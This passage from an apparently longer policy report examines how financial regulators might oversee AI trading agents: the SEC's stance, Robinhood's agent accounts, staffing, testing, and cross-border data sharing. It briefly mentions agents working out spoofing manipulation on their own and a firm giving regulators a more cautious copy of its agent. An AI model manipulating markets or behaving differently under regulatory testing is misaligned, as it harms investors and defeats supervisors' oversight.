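Both authorities moved within months. By the end of June, Breeden was saying that existing rules might need more sophisticated arrangements for agents. This was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because the April letter had already promised to keep the need for "further action or guardrails" under review. The Treasury had told the committee to expect its first designations by the end of the year and made them in July. By early December, however, it had not met the committee's demand on AI companies. Hillier herself now says only that there "may come a time" to consider specific AI firms (quoted in HSF Kramer's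 *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026).

### Whether agents need rules of their own

Most financial rules are technology-neutral, and in Britain named senior managers also answer for what their firms do. Supporters of this approach think it already covers AI agents.

SEC Chairman Atkins said in May 2026 that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC would not dictate their choice of models (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*).

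The U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) reports that financial firms at a Treasury meeting asked for rules on AI to be no stricter than those for people. They have a point, because extra requirements can do harm by keeping a good system out of use. If human reviewers catch 80% of fraudulent payments and an agent would catch 90%, a rule that delays the agent by a year lets through twice as much fraud that year as the agent would have. Some participants also wanted supervisors to give banks credit for AI that reduces their risks.

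A special rulebook would also have to define what counts as an agent. A firm could split its agent into a model that recommends trades and a simple script that carries them out, then argue that neither part was an agent. But a rule limiting the size of any automated order would apply however the firm arranged its software.

At a meeting in March, some industry participants wanted updated guidance on how to validate generative AI, when a person should approve an agent's actions, and who is accountable along the supply chain, the U.S. Treasury (2026) reported. They also wanted to avoid prescriptive rules. It's hard to do both, because guidance clear enough to settle when a person must approve a trade will closely resemble a rule.

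Reed and colleagues doubt that responsibility can rest on the financial firm alone. Regulation is based on the assumption that the firm's staff know the risks and can control them. But the developer of an AI agent's model knows its weaknesses without knowing how a bank will use it, and the bank may not know those weaknesses. A software company between them may also have changed the model for a particular purpose. They would leave the bank primarily responsible but give the developer and the software company duties that match what each knows and controls. Microsoft funded the research, although the paper's proposals would put new duties on companies like Microsoft.

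Holding managers accountable works for part of what went wrong at the fund that ran the gilt agent. If the fund had no way of learning about model updates, the responsible manager could have insisted on a contract that required notice, or tested the new version before letting it trade, and a regulator can fairly ask why the manager didn't. But no reasonable step inside that fund would have shown that fifty-nine competitors were using the same update. Treating agents no more strictly than people also ignores this difference between problems a fund can find on its own and problems it can't.

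Narrow rules may therefore be easier to agree on than a complete rulebook for agents. If firms had to report the model version behind an automated order, regulators would have the information they need without dictating which model a firm uses or how it trades.

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In a 2025 report for its scientific advisers, Cecchetti and colleagues proposed adapting existing tools such as capital requirements and circuit breakers, making AI providers and users bear more of the risk they create, and giving supervisors more resources. The board can't impose these measures, but it can issue warnings and recommendations. Authorities that receive a recommendation must follow it or explain why they haven't.

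British politicians have considered going much further. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. In October, the government proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Smith opposed the addition, partly because Parliament would have little time to examine it. The powers would belong to the government and are aimed at cyberattacks, so they wouldn't let a financial regulator stop a model because its users were all selling gilts.

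### Agents that customers connect to brokerage accounts

The supply chain is hardest to regulate when the customer puts it together. On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood announced accounts in which customers' AI agents can trade shares, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). According to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026), the agents can come from other companies and trade without the customer approving each order.

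LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes Robinhood's terms for AI trading agents. An agent can spend only the money in its own account, but it can see the customer's other accounts, including balances and past trades. Robinhood treats the agent's investment decisions as the customer's, does not guarantee that they are suitable, and warns that trading by an agent may be difficult to stop in real time.

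On 23 June seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), told Atkins in a letter that the AI companies involved had so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework". They requested answers by 31 July to thirteen questions, including whether the SEC had required limits on order sizes or logs of transactions, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, whether brokers keep all their duties when a customer brings an outside agent, and whether the SEC had studied herding. They also asked whether the SEC needed new powers from Congress.

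*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public answer to the letter by 13 August, and none appears to have followed by early December. This is not very surprising, because the SEC doesn't have to answer a letter from members of the minority party. Atkins's principle that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy doesn't settle who is responsible for these accounts. A broker provides access, another company provides the agent, and the customer connects them, so each can say that someone else deployed the tool.

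Existing law could apply to an AI agent's developer if the agent gives what the law defines as investment advice. According to LexBlog, the SEC will probably decide such questions case by case, with years of litigation. The letter's signatories wanted the SEC to return to a rule it proposed in 2023 and withdrew in 2025, which addressed conflicts of interest in technology that steers investors.

Market manipulation by AI agents also raises the problem of proving intent. American law defines spoofing in futures markets as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. If an agent works out this tactic by itself, as simulated traders have done, its owner may not have intended it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, reminded firms in December 2024 that existing law applies to AI but didn't explain how to prove an agent's intent. A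 regulator can sometimes avoid the question by accusing a financial firm of poor supervision, but it couldn't easily do that to an individual who had connected an agent to a savings account.

One advantage of Robinhood's design for regulators is that agents trade in separate accounts, so the broker already knows which orders come from them. The SEC could ask brokers to mark those orders without first deciding who is legally the adviser. Orders from agents that log in as the customer would still go unmarked.

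### Staff, computers and access to models

Regulators need people who can use their powers. PayTechLaw put the EU's initial staff for overseeing technology suppliers at about thirty, or 1.6 for each of the 19 companies, although national regulators also contribute staff to the inspection teams. One American bank examination can occupy a dozen people for weeks.

The SEC lost nearly 20% of its staff and brought the fewest enforcement cases in a decade, according to a critical letter to SEC Chair Atkins that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted on its website in March. That month, Atkins (2026) said in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* that the agency did not want to remain "tethered to the tools of a bygone era". Better software can replace some routine checks, but not the specialist who notices that a firm has sent the regulator a more cautious copy of its agent.

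British regulators may be able to charge for overseeing critical third parties. They are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The Bank of England already uses AI to analyse large datasets, and its supervisors are exploring language models that can extract information from documents.

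Computing power should not be a serious obstacle to testing agents. If a regulator tested sixty firms' agents on 200 scenarios, ten times each, it would need 120,000 runs. At $1 a run, that would cost $120,000, less than employing many specialists for a year. Building a digital twin would cost far more, mainly because somebody has to collect and clean the data.

Access to the models is harder to arrange, because a regulator needs the exact version that firms use and would ideally test the next one before it reaches them. The Bank works with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to understand how agents might threaten financial stability. To predict the effect of an update well, they need both the institute's ability to examine a model's behaviour and the Bank's knowledge of which firms have borrowed heavily and what they own.

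Smith cites research by the Center for Governance on AI, which found that 7% of model releases were delayed or withheld in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation for the delays and worries about falling behind. A delay could also give British regulators time to test a model, but it wouldn't protect the gilt market from foreign funds whose agents were already using it.

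### Information that crosses borders

Most of the companies that build the leading models are American, and a fund in New York can sell gilts as easily as one in London. A European regulator may designate a local subsidiary while the engineers and records are with the parent company. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud providers. DORA requires a designated foreign supplier to set up an EU subsidiary, but regulators can inspect its offices outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the host country accepts.

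British and EU regulators have signed a memorandum on coordinating and sharing information about critical suppliers, which could keep a cloud company from having to answer the same questions twice. After Bloomberg was designated a critical supplier, its European director, Constantin Cotzias, called for "a coherent global approach". Securities regulators in many countries have also agreed to help with one another's investigations, but their agreement was designed for written requests about suspected misconduct, not for comparing AI agents' trades during a sell-off.

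Governments may also restrict information sharing for security reasons. The British cybersecurity bill would limit it to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The alliance includes the United States, where the main AI companies are, but not Japan or Singapore, both important financial centres.

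Regulators could avoid exchanging raw data if each calculated how similarly the agents in its own country behave, but those figures would miss pairs of agents in different countries. If thirty of the sixty agents were in London and thirty in New York, 900 of the 1,770 pairs, slightly more than half, would include one agent from each city. To cover those pairs, the regulators would have to combine the agents' orders, perhaps with the masking method described earlier, and agree beforehand on the format and on who could see the result.

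### What would need new law

| What officials want to do | What they would mainly need |
|---|---|
| Ask regulated firms which models their trading agents use | Staff to ask and compare the answers |
| Require model versions in British transaction reports | A change to FCA rules, without an Act of Parliament |
| Test many firms' agents in the same crisis | Money, skilled staff and secure copies of the agents |
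| Inspect an AI developer regularly | Designation in Britain or the EU; probably new law for non-bank uses in the US |
| Order a developer to withdraw a version from financial firms | Designation in Britain; elsewhere, orders to the financial firms or new law |
| Compare agents' trades in several countries | An agreement between regulators, and in some places permission to share confidential data |
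| Make the builder of a customer's agent act as an adviser | A decision by the SEC, which courts may overturn, or a law from Congress |

Until regulators have designated an AI developer, they can ask it to cooperate voluntarily. It could agree to warn them before each model update, keep the old version available for a few weeks and provide an emergency contact. In Britain, an industry group that the Bank helps lead has already published a voluntary model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms. A developer could accept cooperation terms within weeks, much sooner than Parliament could pass a law. But it could also withdraw from them, and may be most reluctant to share its records just after an update has gone wrong.
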